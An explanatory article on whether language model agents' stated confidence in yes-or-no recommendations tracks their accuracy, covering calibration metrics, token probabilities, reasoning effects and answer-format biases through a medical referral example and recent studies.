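# Yes-or-no recommendations from language model agents, and whether their stated confidence tracks accuracy

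## What would it mean for a yes-or-no recommendation to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The idea developed in meteorology and the psychology of judgement, and researchers now apply it to language models. People increasingly ask these models for yes-or-no recommendations, which often come with a figure such as "95% confident". The question is whether about 95% of the recommendations given with that figure are right.

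An agent here is a language model that takes several steps or uses tools before it answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as breaking goals into plans, calling external tools, retrieving documents and keeping a memory. For example, an agent recommending whether to refer a patient for a diagnostic test might open the case file, fetch the latest blood results and look up a guideline before writing "yes" or "no". A model without these steps would receive everything in one prompt and answer at once.

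### The recommendation as a classifier

A binary classifier is any procedure that sorts cases into two classes. The referral agent is one if "yes" means that the patient has the condition the test looks for and "no" means that the patient doesn't. Its errors are either false positives, which send patients without the condition for a needless test, or false negatives, which leave a patient's illness unnoticed for longer.

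Suppose the agent processes 1,000 files, and 100 of the patients have the condition. It answers "yes" for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who get a "yes", here 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without it who get a "no", here 810 of 900, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 890 of 1,000, or 89%.

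Accuracy alone can mislead when the condition is rare. An agent that answered "no" to every file would be 90% accurate, slightly better than the 89% of the agent in the example, but would have a sensitivity of zero. Accuracy also hides how reliable each answer is. The agent in the example gave 170 yeses, of which 80 were right (47%), and 830 noes, of which 810 were right (98%), so a doctor has much more reason to trust a no than a yes.

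### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard definition, under which a judge is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true propositions among all those given a certain probability equals that probability. A judge is overconfident if only 70% of the propositions given a probability of 80% are true, and underconfident if 95% of them are. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so one false proposition that was given a probability of 70% doesn't show whether the judge is calibrated.

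A bare "yes" is therefore neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because it has no number to compare with a frequency. Calibration applies only when each recommendation carries a probability, and it is then a property of the whole collection of recommendations, not of any single one.

Suppose the referral agent attaches a confidence to each answer, meaning a probability that the answer is right. The usual summary of its calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is the best value. To compute it, the analyst groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

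Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Medical statisticians call this measure the c-statistic and usually use it to compare patients with and without an illness.

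The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, coded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, liken the coded result to a clairvoyant's forecast, so the score measures the distance from perfect foresight. Someone who always writes 50% scores exactly 0.25.

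Three hypothetical ways of assigning confidence to the same 1,000 recommendations show how much these measures can differ. For ECE, each distinct confidence value is its own group.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% on every file | 0 | 0.50 | 0.098 |
| 47% on every "yes", 98% on every "no" | about 0 | 0.86 | 0.062 |
| 99% on every right answer, 95% on every wrong one | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.099 |

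The constant score of 89% is perfectly calibrated, since 89% of the answers are right, but it can't help a doctor decide which files to look at again because every file has the same score. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give this case as their reason for reporting AUROC next to ECE. Scoring every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 95% has the opposite defect. The scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a doctor who relied on an answer because it was scored 95% would be wrong every time. The two schemes have almost equal Brier scores, so the Brier score alone would not show which defect was present.

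A score can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead about the yeses, because the definition compares only cases that share a score. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call this moderate calibration: of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 have the illness. They distinguish it from a strong form, which they consider utopian, in which the estimate is right for every combination of patient characteristics. The constant 89% meets the moderate standard across all the files but not among the yeses alone, where the accuracy is 47%.

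A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still overestimate the risk itself. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had checked on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. With 20% risk as the cut-off for treatment, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. The error can be larger still, even when the ranking is perfect. *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis*, a systematic review, notes that a model could predict a 20% risk of death where the true risk is 2% and still rank the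 patients perfectly.

Language models can show the reverse pattern, in which stated confidence is close to accuracy overall but ranks answers poorly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares the confidence that small open models expressed in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers, using factual and mathematical questions. On the 842 questions with every signal available, confidence in words had about half the calibration error of sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070). It also had half the resolution, the component of the Brier score that rewards separating likely successes from likely failures, and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models answered only 28% of these questions correctly, and the confidence values stayed near that rate, which is a milder form of the constant-score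 problem. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and chose among five verbal labels, which the researchers converted to probabilities, so the result isn't evidence about how a larger model uses a scale from 0 to 100.

### Outcome probability and confidence in an answer

A percentage next to a recommendation can refer to two things. The outcome probability is the probability that the event or condition holds, whatever the agent recommends. In the example, it is the probability that the patient has the condition. Confidence in an answer is the probability that the agent's answer is right.

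In psychology, Lichtenstein and colleagues describe two ways to ask for someone's confidence on a question with two possible answers. In the "full-range" method, the experimenter names one answer and the subject gives its probability, from 0 to 1. In the "half-range" method, the subject first picks the likelier answer and then gives the probability that it is correct, which should be at least 0.5. Yates and colleagues used the half-range method with a printed scale from 50% to 100%, and note that the number applies to the event "The answer I chose is correct."

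Researchers prompt language models in both ways. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the evidence and the event, with no actions or payoffs, and asks for the event's probability as a number between 0 and 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) first has the model answer a multiple-choice question, then asks it "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" on a scale from 0% to 100%.

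For a yes-or-no question about a fact, a reader can convert the agent's confidence in its answer into a probability of "yes". If the agent answers "no, the patient does not have the condition" with confidence *c*, the implied probability of the condition is 1 − *c*. A "no" at 80% implies a 20% chance of illness. A "no" at 40% implies a 60% chance, which contradicts the answer because "yes" would be more likely. A coherent agent therefore never reports confidence below 50%, and a report of 50% means it considers both answers equally likely. With four options, the minimum is lower, and an agent can coherently report 40% confidence in the best one.

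Converting an outcome probability into confidence in a yes-or-no answer also changes what a test of discrimination measures. An agent might give half of its patients an outcome probability of 10% and the other half 90%, both well calibrated, and answer "no" and "yes" accordingly. These probabilities separate sick patients from healthy ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. But the agent is 90% confident in every answer, so its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, even though its recommendations are useful. To interpret a reported AUROC, readers need to know whether it compares sick patients with healthy ones or right answers with wrong ones.

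"Should this patient be referred?" is a question about an action, and the conversion does not work for such questions. In the example of the 1,000 files, only 47% of the yeses went to patients with the condition. "Yes, this patient has the condition, 47% confident" contradicts itself, but "yes, refer" may be excellent advice at a 47% chance of illness, or even at 15%, if missing the illness is much worse than ordering a needless test. The decision threshold, the outcome probability above which "yes" is the better recommendation, depends on how bad each error is. An agent could therefore put the chance of illness at 15% and be 95% confident that referral is the right course. A doctor who read the 95% as the chance of illness would greatly overestimate it.

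Experiments can distinguish a model's probability estimate from its choice by asking for each separately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using simplified diagnostic tasks from four medical settings. They gave a model the patient's details and asked for the probability of the condition, then gave it the same details in a fresh context and asked for an action. For every patient, this gives a probability, a choice and, once the diagnosis is known, a result.

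### Where a confidence number comes from

Researchers obtain confidence numbers in four main ways, which differ in the access to the model that they require.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when someone asks how sure it is of its answer. It requires only the model's text output, so any user of a commercial chatbot can get it at almost no extra cost. Researchers also call it "verbalized" or "self-reported" confidence.

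Sampling agreement is the share of repeated runs on the same question that give the same answer. If the referral agent processes one file ten times and answers "yes" in eight runs, the agreement on "yes" is 80%. Measuring agreement also requires only text output, but ten runs cost ten times as much as one, which is a significant expense if the agent makes many tool calls per run.

Answer-token probability is the probability the model assigned to the word it gave as its answer. A language model produces text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so "yes" and "no" each have one when the model answers. Not every provider gives access to these probabilities. In a variant known as P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of "true". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026)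 treats such scores as probabilities of being right only after recalibration, which means fitting them to past cases with known results.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. A probe for the referral agent might learn from past files which activation patterns preceded wrong recommendations. This requires training cases with known labels. It also requires access to the inside of the model, which Lin and colleagues note is unavailable for many deployed agents.

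The four sources do not all measure the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues found that raw stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the sampling and probe signals (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086), while those two signals agreed moderately with each other in most of the settings. With an agent, all four sources may also fail to reflect an error that arises outside the model, such as when the hospital database returns last year's blood results as though they were new.

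## Why does a direct yes or no carry no probability?

Before a language model writes "yes", it computes a probability for that word and every alternative, but users normally see only the word. Even if they could see the probability, they would often learn little about the patient from it, because the model's written reasoning can push it close to 1 and because the choice between "yes" and "no" also depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

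### From a distribution to a word

The softmax function turns the model's scores for the possible tokens into probabilities that sum to 1. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the text and discards the probabilities unless a developer has asked to keep them.

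Suppose the referral agent gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for one patient's file and 0.97 for another's. Greedy decoding produces "yes" for both, so the doctor can't tell which answer was less certain. Sampling would produce "no" for the first patient in 45% of runs, but each run would still return only "yes" or "no".

Conventional classifiers, such as logistic regression, produce a probability for each class, to which the user applies a cut-off. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that prompting a language model for a label does not directly give class probabilities.

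The discarded probabilities can hold useful information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, studied models that grade other models' responses, here on a scale from 1 to 9. They compared taking the most probable grade with averaging all nine grades, weighted by their probabilities. They measured how often each method picked the response that human annotators preferred, across 2,985 pairs. When GPT-4o graded each response separately and without written reasoning, averaging raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Part of the gain came from the 17% of pairs where GPT-4o's most probable grades were tied, on which averaging was 72% accurate. Averaging did better in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and datasets.

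### Why the answer-token probability is rarely a substitute

A developer could try to recover the missing probability by requesting "logprobs", the logarithms of the token probabilities, but the main commercial providers now offer little access to them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove requests for logprobs unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, so developers can't get answer-token probabilities from either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, but developers can get logprobs from them only with reasoning turned off.

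Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the corresponding field empty. Merdjanovska and colleagues also list Claude among the interfaces that don't return logprobs.

Google added logprobs to Gemini and then appears to have withdrawn them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users later reported an error message that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro didn't support the feature. Another user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that it worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash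 but not with the two newer models. A reply in that thread described the change as intended for all 3.X models. These forum posts are weaker evidence than official documentation. Anyone running an open model on their own hardware can still read the whole distribution.

Access alone doesn't solve the problem if the model reasons before it answers. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and compute the probability of the final word from the question and those steps together. The overall probability of "yes" for a patient's file is a sum over all the reasoning texts the model might have written:

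P(yes | file) = Σ P(reasoning | file) × P(yes | file, reasoning)

Suppose that, for a given file, the model has a 70% chance of writing reasoning that favours referral and a 30% chance of writing reasoning against it, and that the final word matches the reasoning's conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. In any single run, however, the developer will usually see a final word with a probability of 0.99, whichever way the reasoning went. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes, and the final word's probability doesn't show it.

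Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect "implicit answer conditioning". They tested open models that answer questions about images, with and without a prompt to reason first. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it made answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In one example, a model answered 3 inches when the correct length was 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as its reasoning converged on it. Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence on average, so length doesn't explain the effect. Agreement across ten sampled runs remained reliable, as the sum above would suggest, because each run draws a new reasoning text.

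The same narrowing occurs in text-only tasks. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses, the standard deviation of its judgement averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a spread of 0.002, a close call is almost indistinguishable from an obvious one.

Models often settle on an answer long before they write it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) located the first step at which a model, if interrupted, would give its final answer. Across five models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. A model could still waver after the first match, so this measure may place the commitment too early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through the reasoning. For the open model gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, that probability tended to jump rather than climb gradually.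 Across datasets, this model settled after 43–68% of its reasoning tokens, and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often settled after only 13–23%. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) measures confidence from the reasoning tokens alone, because it treats the answer tokens as mostly a summary of a conclusion already reached, whose probability can be high however poor the reasoning was.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that in four models that answered without reasoning, recalibrated answer-token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, better than the models' stated confidence. In reasoning models, the probabilities lost that advantage, and stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations of model and dataset where both scores were available.

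Switching off the reasoning restores some of the spread of probability across the answers but can lower accuracy. Prometheus-2-7B, one of the small judge models that Wang and colleagues tested, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% accuracy on one dataset when it had to choose between two responses without reasoning first.

Even without reasoning, the probability of an answer depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to questions from four datasets and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average after the question alone was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, while the average after the original prompt was above it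 in all 20. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. A token probability is therefore the probability of text in a given context, and only a comparison with known results can show how it relates to the probability of being right.

### How costs enter the answer

The decision threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the outcome probability, here the chance of illness. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, meaning how much worse "yes" is than "no" for a healthy patient. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, meaning how much worse "no" is than "yes" for a sick one. Right answers then cost nothing, and the expected costs are:

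- "yes": (1 − *p*) × C_FP
- "no": *p* × C_FN

"Yes" is the better recommendation when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN. Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so "yes" is better whenever *p* is above the decision threshold

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. For a patient with a 30% chance of illness, and with the cost of a false alarm set to 1, the better answer changes as a missed case becomes more serious:

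| Cost of a missed case | Threshold t | Expected cost of "yes" | Expected cost of "no" | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.3 | no |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.6 | no |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 1.2 | yes |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 2.7 | yes |

Two agents could therefore agree completely about the patient and still give opposite recommendations. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 and "yes" is right, but if the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and "no" is right.

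A yes-or-no answer depends on both how likely the agent thinks the illness is and how bad it thinks each kind of mistake would be, and the agent rarely states the second judgment. A doctor might know that the agent says "yes" when it puts the chance of illness above 10%, while her own threshold is 50%. A "yes" wouldn't help her, because the agent's estimate could be 12% or 95%. A "no" would be more useful, since a chance below 10% is also below 50%. If she didn't know the agent's threshold, she couldn't infer a range from either answer. The wording of the question can also push a model towards one answer, which makes its estimate even harder to infer.

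The consequences of each kind of error also limit what answer-token probabilities can show. If an agent put the chance of illness at 30% and recommended referral for any chance above 10%, the case for referral would be clear, and it might write "yes" with a probability of 0.99. That figure would accurately describe how likely the agent was to recommend referral, but a reader couldn't work out the 30% estimate from it.

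### What "90% confident" may refer to

If the agent adds "90% confident" to its recommendation, the figure may mean the probability that the patient has the illness or the probability that referral is the best course. In the second case, the remaining 10% could include doubt that the risk is above the threshold, since the agent may have estimated it poorly.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% chance of illness, and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm while a missed case does 9. If the doctor refers them all, about 70 will have a needless test, for a total of 70 units. If she refers none, about 30 cases will be missed, for a total of 270. Referral is therefore the right advice for all 100 patients, including the roughly 70 who turn out to be healthy.

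An evaluation that counts a "yes" as right only when the patient is ill would reverse this judgement, giving referring everyone an accuracy of 30% and referring no one an accuracy of 70%. An agent that attached "90% confident" to each referral would appear badly overconfident, even if it meant only that referral was the best course. An evaluator must therefore establish what the figure refers to before checking it. Checking whether a course of action was best is also harder than checking a diagnosis, because it requires an estimate of the risk and agreement on how much each kind of error matters.

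A similar ambiguity affects confidence in answers to factual questions. Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence, then asked them separately whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct (an average AUROC difference of 0.16). This gap could have arisen even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, provided the models withheld answers below some confidence level. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with answer-token probability in the models that didn't reason. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49), which suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. The experiment involved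 no medical advice or explicit penalties for errors, so it doesn't show how models use stated confidence when they recommend an action.

### Scoring a set of bare answers

Bare answers also limit what an evaluator can measure. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy patients who get a "yes". To draw one, the evaluator needs a score for each patient. She starts with a cut-off so high that no one gets a "yes", lowers it step by step until everyone does, and plots a point at each step. Bare answers have a fixed cut-off, so they give only one point on the curve.

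The agent that processed 1,000 files had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which puts its point at a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.8. Two straight lines can join this point to the corners of the plot, where no one or everyone gets a "yes". The area under them is

(0.1 × 0.8) / 2 + 0.9 × (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85.

The area of 0.85 equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, as the area does for any single point. It is also the AUROC from treating "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The lines show what a doctor could achieve by overriding some of the agent's answers at random. With probabilities, she could do better by overriding the closest calls first. Many ROC curves pass through the same point, so the 0.85 doesn't show how well the agent would perform at another cut-off.

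Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, ran into this limit when they used hospital discharge notes to predict whether patients would die within 30 or 90 days. Their main measure was AUROC, but one of their prompts told the model to answer only "alive" or "death". That prompt gave them no probabilities, so they reported precision, recall and the F1 score instead. Precision is the share of yeses that are right, recall is another name for sensitivity, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The referral agent has a precision of 47%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.59. All three describe performance at the cut-off the agent happened to use.

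The Brier score also becomes much less informative. If the evaluator codes "yes" as a probability of 1 and "no" as 0, the squared difference from the result is 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one. The average is then the error rate, which is 110 of 1,000 files, or 0.11. This coding treats every answer as certain, although the agent never claimed certainty. The same answers scored 0.062 with the hit rates of 47% and 98% attached to them.

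A calibration curve plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities, so no one can draw one from bare answers.

### When a direct answer is enough

Direct answers take little compute because the model writes only a word or a label. In tests with the open model Qwen3-32B, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that asking for a label and a confidence figure took 1.7 times as much compute as asking for the label alone, and that sampling four answers took four times as much. Direct answers are also easy to act on. The doctor must eventually decide whether to refer the patient, and if she is given a probability, she must first choose a threshold.

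A direct answer is enough when the relative harm of each kind of error is known and fixed and someone has measured the agent's accuracy on similar cases. Suppose a hospital has decided that a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1, the agent's 90 false alarms and 20 missed cases on the 1,000 test files add up to 90 + 20 × 9 = 270. Referring everyone would total 900, and so would referring no one. If these are the only options, the hospital can adopt the agent without seeing a probability.

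The conclusion may not hold if the costs change. If both kinds of error cost the same, the agent's errors on the same files would cost 110, while referring no one would cost 100. The hospital would then do better without the agent, even though the agent's answers had not changed. If the agent gave well-calibrated probabilities instead, the hospital could keep using it and raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5.

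A change in the patients can have the same effect. If only 10 of 1,000 patients had the condition, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the agent would find 8 of the 10 and raise 99 false alarms, so only 7% of its yeses would be right. With a missed case still counted as nine false alarms, its errors would be equivalent to 117 false alarms, compared with 90 for referring no one. Probabilities fitted to the old patients would also need correcting, so the hospital would have to test the agent again on the new patients whether it gave probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

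## Does asking for yes or no change the judgement itself?

A hospital that tests an agent learns how it answers one particular prompt. If someone later rewords the question or replaces a rating scale with "yes" or "no", the agent may require more or less evidence before saying "yes", even though the patients and the consequences of errors are the same. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 looked for such shifts by giving the same models the same cases in different formats.

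### Graded answers and forced choices

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The models simulated survey respondents rather than giving their own opinions. Each respondent had a profile listing details such as age, education and political views. Using the same profiles in both formats, the models rated support from 0 to 10 in the graded format and answered "yes" for support or "no" for opposition in the binary format.

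To compare the formats, the researchers counted ratings above 5 as support and ratings below 5 as opposition, and assigned ratings of exactly 5 at random. The models supported 74.5% of the statements in the graded format but 60.7% when they had to say yes or no. Support was also lower than in the graded format when the models answered with digits. It was 65.7% with "1" for support and "0" for opposition, and 58.7% with the digits swapped, so a bias against the word "yes" can't explain the whole drop.

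The conversion assumes that a model would switch from "no" to "yes" at 5. A respondent who rates a statement 6 might still decline to endorse it, so the drop shows that the two formats give different results but doesn't show which is right. A second task allowed a comparison with existing human ratings of the sentiment of 213 news headlines. Compared with those ratings, the models' binary answers leaned towards "negative". Their graded answers showed no significant lean, though that estimate was imprecise.

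| Format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6, split at the midpoint | 39.9% |
| Arbitrary letters, K and L | 24.6% |
| "Yes" means positive | 23.2% |
| "No" means positive | 59.3% |

The last two rows show a separate preference for the word "No". The share of headlines judged positive more than doubled when the question asked whether a headline was negative instead of whether it was positive. Lu and colleagues found no significant label preference for the value statements, where the swapped labels were digits.

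### Separating the word from the verdict

People in surveys tend to agree with statements whatever their content, a habit known as acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models do the same, using classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the German task, for example, the neutral version asked the model to label a clause "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

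In English, the models leaned towards "no", the opposite of what acquiescence would produce. GPT-4o chose the second of the two options for 1,265 of the 3,394 neutral English questions, but answered "no" to 2,145 of the yes-or-no versions. Across the five models, this increase ranged from 31% to 203%. The models showed no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concluded that the models favoured the word "no" even when it meant agreement, but the counts better fit a lean towards rejecting the statement. Braun's evidence was that four of the five models answered "no" to the "disagree" version more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. However, "no, I don't disagree" amounts to choosing the first option, so the natural comparison is with that option. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times in the neutral version and answered "no" to the "disagree" version only 1,476 times. The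 counts for the other four models also fell. The double negative may also have confused the models.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. A yes-or-no answer combines a verdict (affirming or rejecting what the question proposes), a word ("yes" or "no") and the position of that option in the prompt (first or second). Huang varied all three independently, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials across 23 configurations, because some models were tested with more than one reasoning setting.

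The first step is to ask the model whether it approves of a course of action and, in a separate request, whether it opposes it. Let *p*₊ be the share of runs in which it answers "yes" to the first question, and *p*₋ the share in which it answers "no" to the second. Both answers favour the course, so the difference, *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋, is zero for a consistent model. If a model says "yes" to "approve" in 30% of runs and "no" to "oppose" in 90%, then *b* is −0.6, a strong bias towards "no".

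The second step is to repeat both questions with "no" printed before "yes". Changing the order reverses a pull towards a position but leaves a pull towards a word unchanged. Half the sum of the two differences therefore measures the pull towards a word, and half the gap between them measures the pull towards a position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the difference with "yes" first was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a pull towards the option printed last. Fewer than half of the planned sets of answers were complete for this estimate.

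In the third step, the model answers with a letter instead of a word, using "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Huang tested all eight combinations of letter assignment, verb and printed order. Huang uses "verdict attachment" to mean any preference for the affirmative answer that remains, whichever letter stands for it and wherever it appears.

Some of the newest models in the study looked almost unbiased until this third step. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a difference of −0.08 in the ordinary yes-or-no test, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With letters, its pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 showed pulls of +0.26 and +0.32 in its two configurations. The Luna result depends on how Huang reversed the question. When he rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the pull shrank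 to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero.

Reasoning reduced some of these pulls but did not remove them all. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at high reasoning effort, while its ordinary yes-or-no difference hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost most of its pull towards a position at maximum effort but kept its pull towards a word.

The pulls mattered most in close cases. Huang measured each model's stance on a dilemma, θ, with separate rating questions, from −1 (against the course) to 1 (for it), and fitted the equations

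*p*₊ = σ((θ + *m*) / *s*) and *p*₋ = σ((θ − *m*) / *s*),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), *m* is the strength of the pull and *s* is how gradually the answers change with the stance. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. A model with no stance (θ = 0) would favour the course in 73% of runs under one wording and 27% under the other. With a firm stance of 0.8, the shares would be 99% and 95%. A set of easy cases can therefore make a model look consistent when it isn't.

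### A direction that varies by model

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so Huang's experiment can't show whether a pull makes a model less accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) uses questions with known answers about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, it follows that they might be there, but not that they certainly will be.

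The researchers measured bias as accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus accuracy on questions where "no" is correct, so a model that always says "yes" scores 1 and one that always says "no" scores −1. Across 29 models, bias ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The Qwen model answered "yes" to nearly everything and was right 54.8% of the time overall. Only nine models scored above 50% on both kinds of question. The researchers switched off reasoning or set it low wherever they could, so these results describe direct answers.

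Among larger models, Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards "no" (−0.25) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards "yes" (+0.10), so even models from one developer can differ. Opus 4.7's lean came almost entirely from negated questions. On affirmative questions, it was right 89% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 87% when it was "no". A bias measured with one style of question may therefore not apply to another, and no single correction for "no" bias would suit all models.

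### What a single answer hides

A model can give different answers to an identically worded question on different runs. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true or false. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and counted an answer as right if it matched the published finding.

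| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all runs | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |

*AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release about the study, gives ChatGPT's consistency as 73%, rounded from 72.9%. That figure understates consistency because it counts only hypotheses that the model judged correctly every time.

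When asked about each hypothesis ten times, GPT-5 mini gave split answers for about 13% of the hypotheses, and those answers were right only about half the time. A user who asked once would have had no sign of the split. Repeating the question exposes this instability, but not errors that the model makes consistently. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 84% of the time, only slightly more often than the overall 80%, but confidence measured by sampling agreement would have been 100% for all of them.

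GPT-5 mini's stable errors were mostly hypotheses it wrongly called true, and it was right about only 16.4% of those that the published research had not supported. Its overall accuracy was 80%, which is possible only if at least three quarters of the hypotheses were supported, so answering "true" every time would have been almost as accurate. Cicek and colleagues interpret the pattern as a tendency to affirm whatever statement the model is given, but it could also reflect a reasonable expectation that published hypotheses are usually supported. Asking about the opposite of each hypothesis would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers repeated a single prompt.

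### How a shift changes the errors

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study yes-or-no judgements, separates how well someone tells cases apart from how readily they say "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models, with *H* for sensitivity and *FA* for the false-positive rate:

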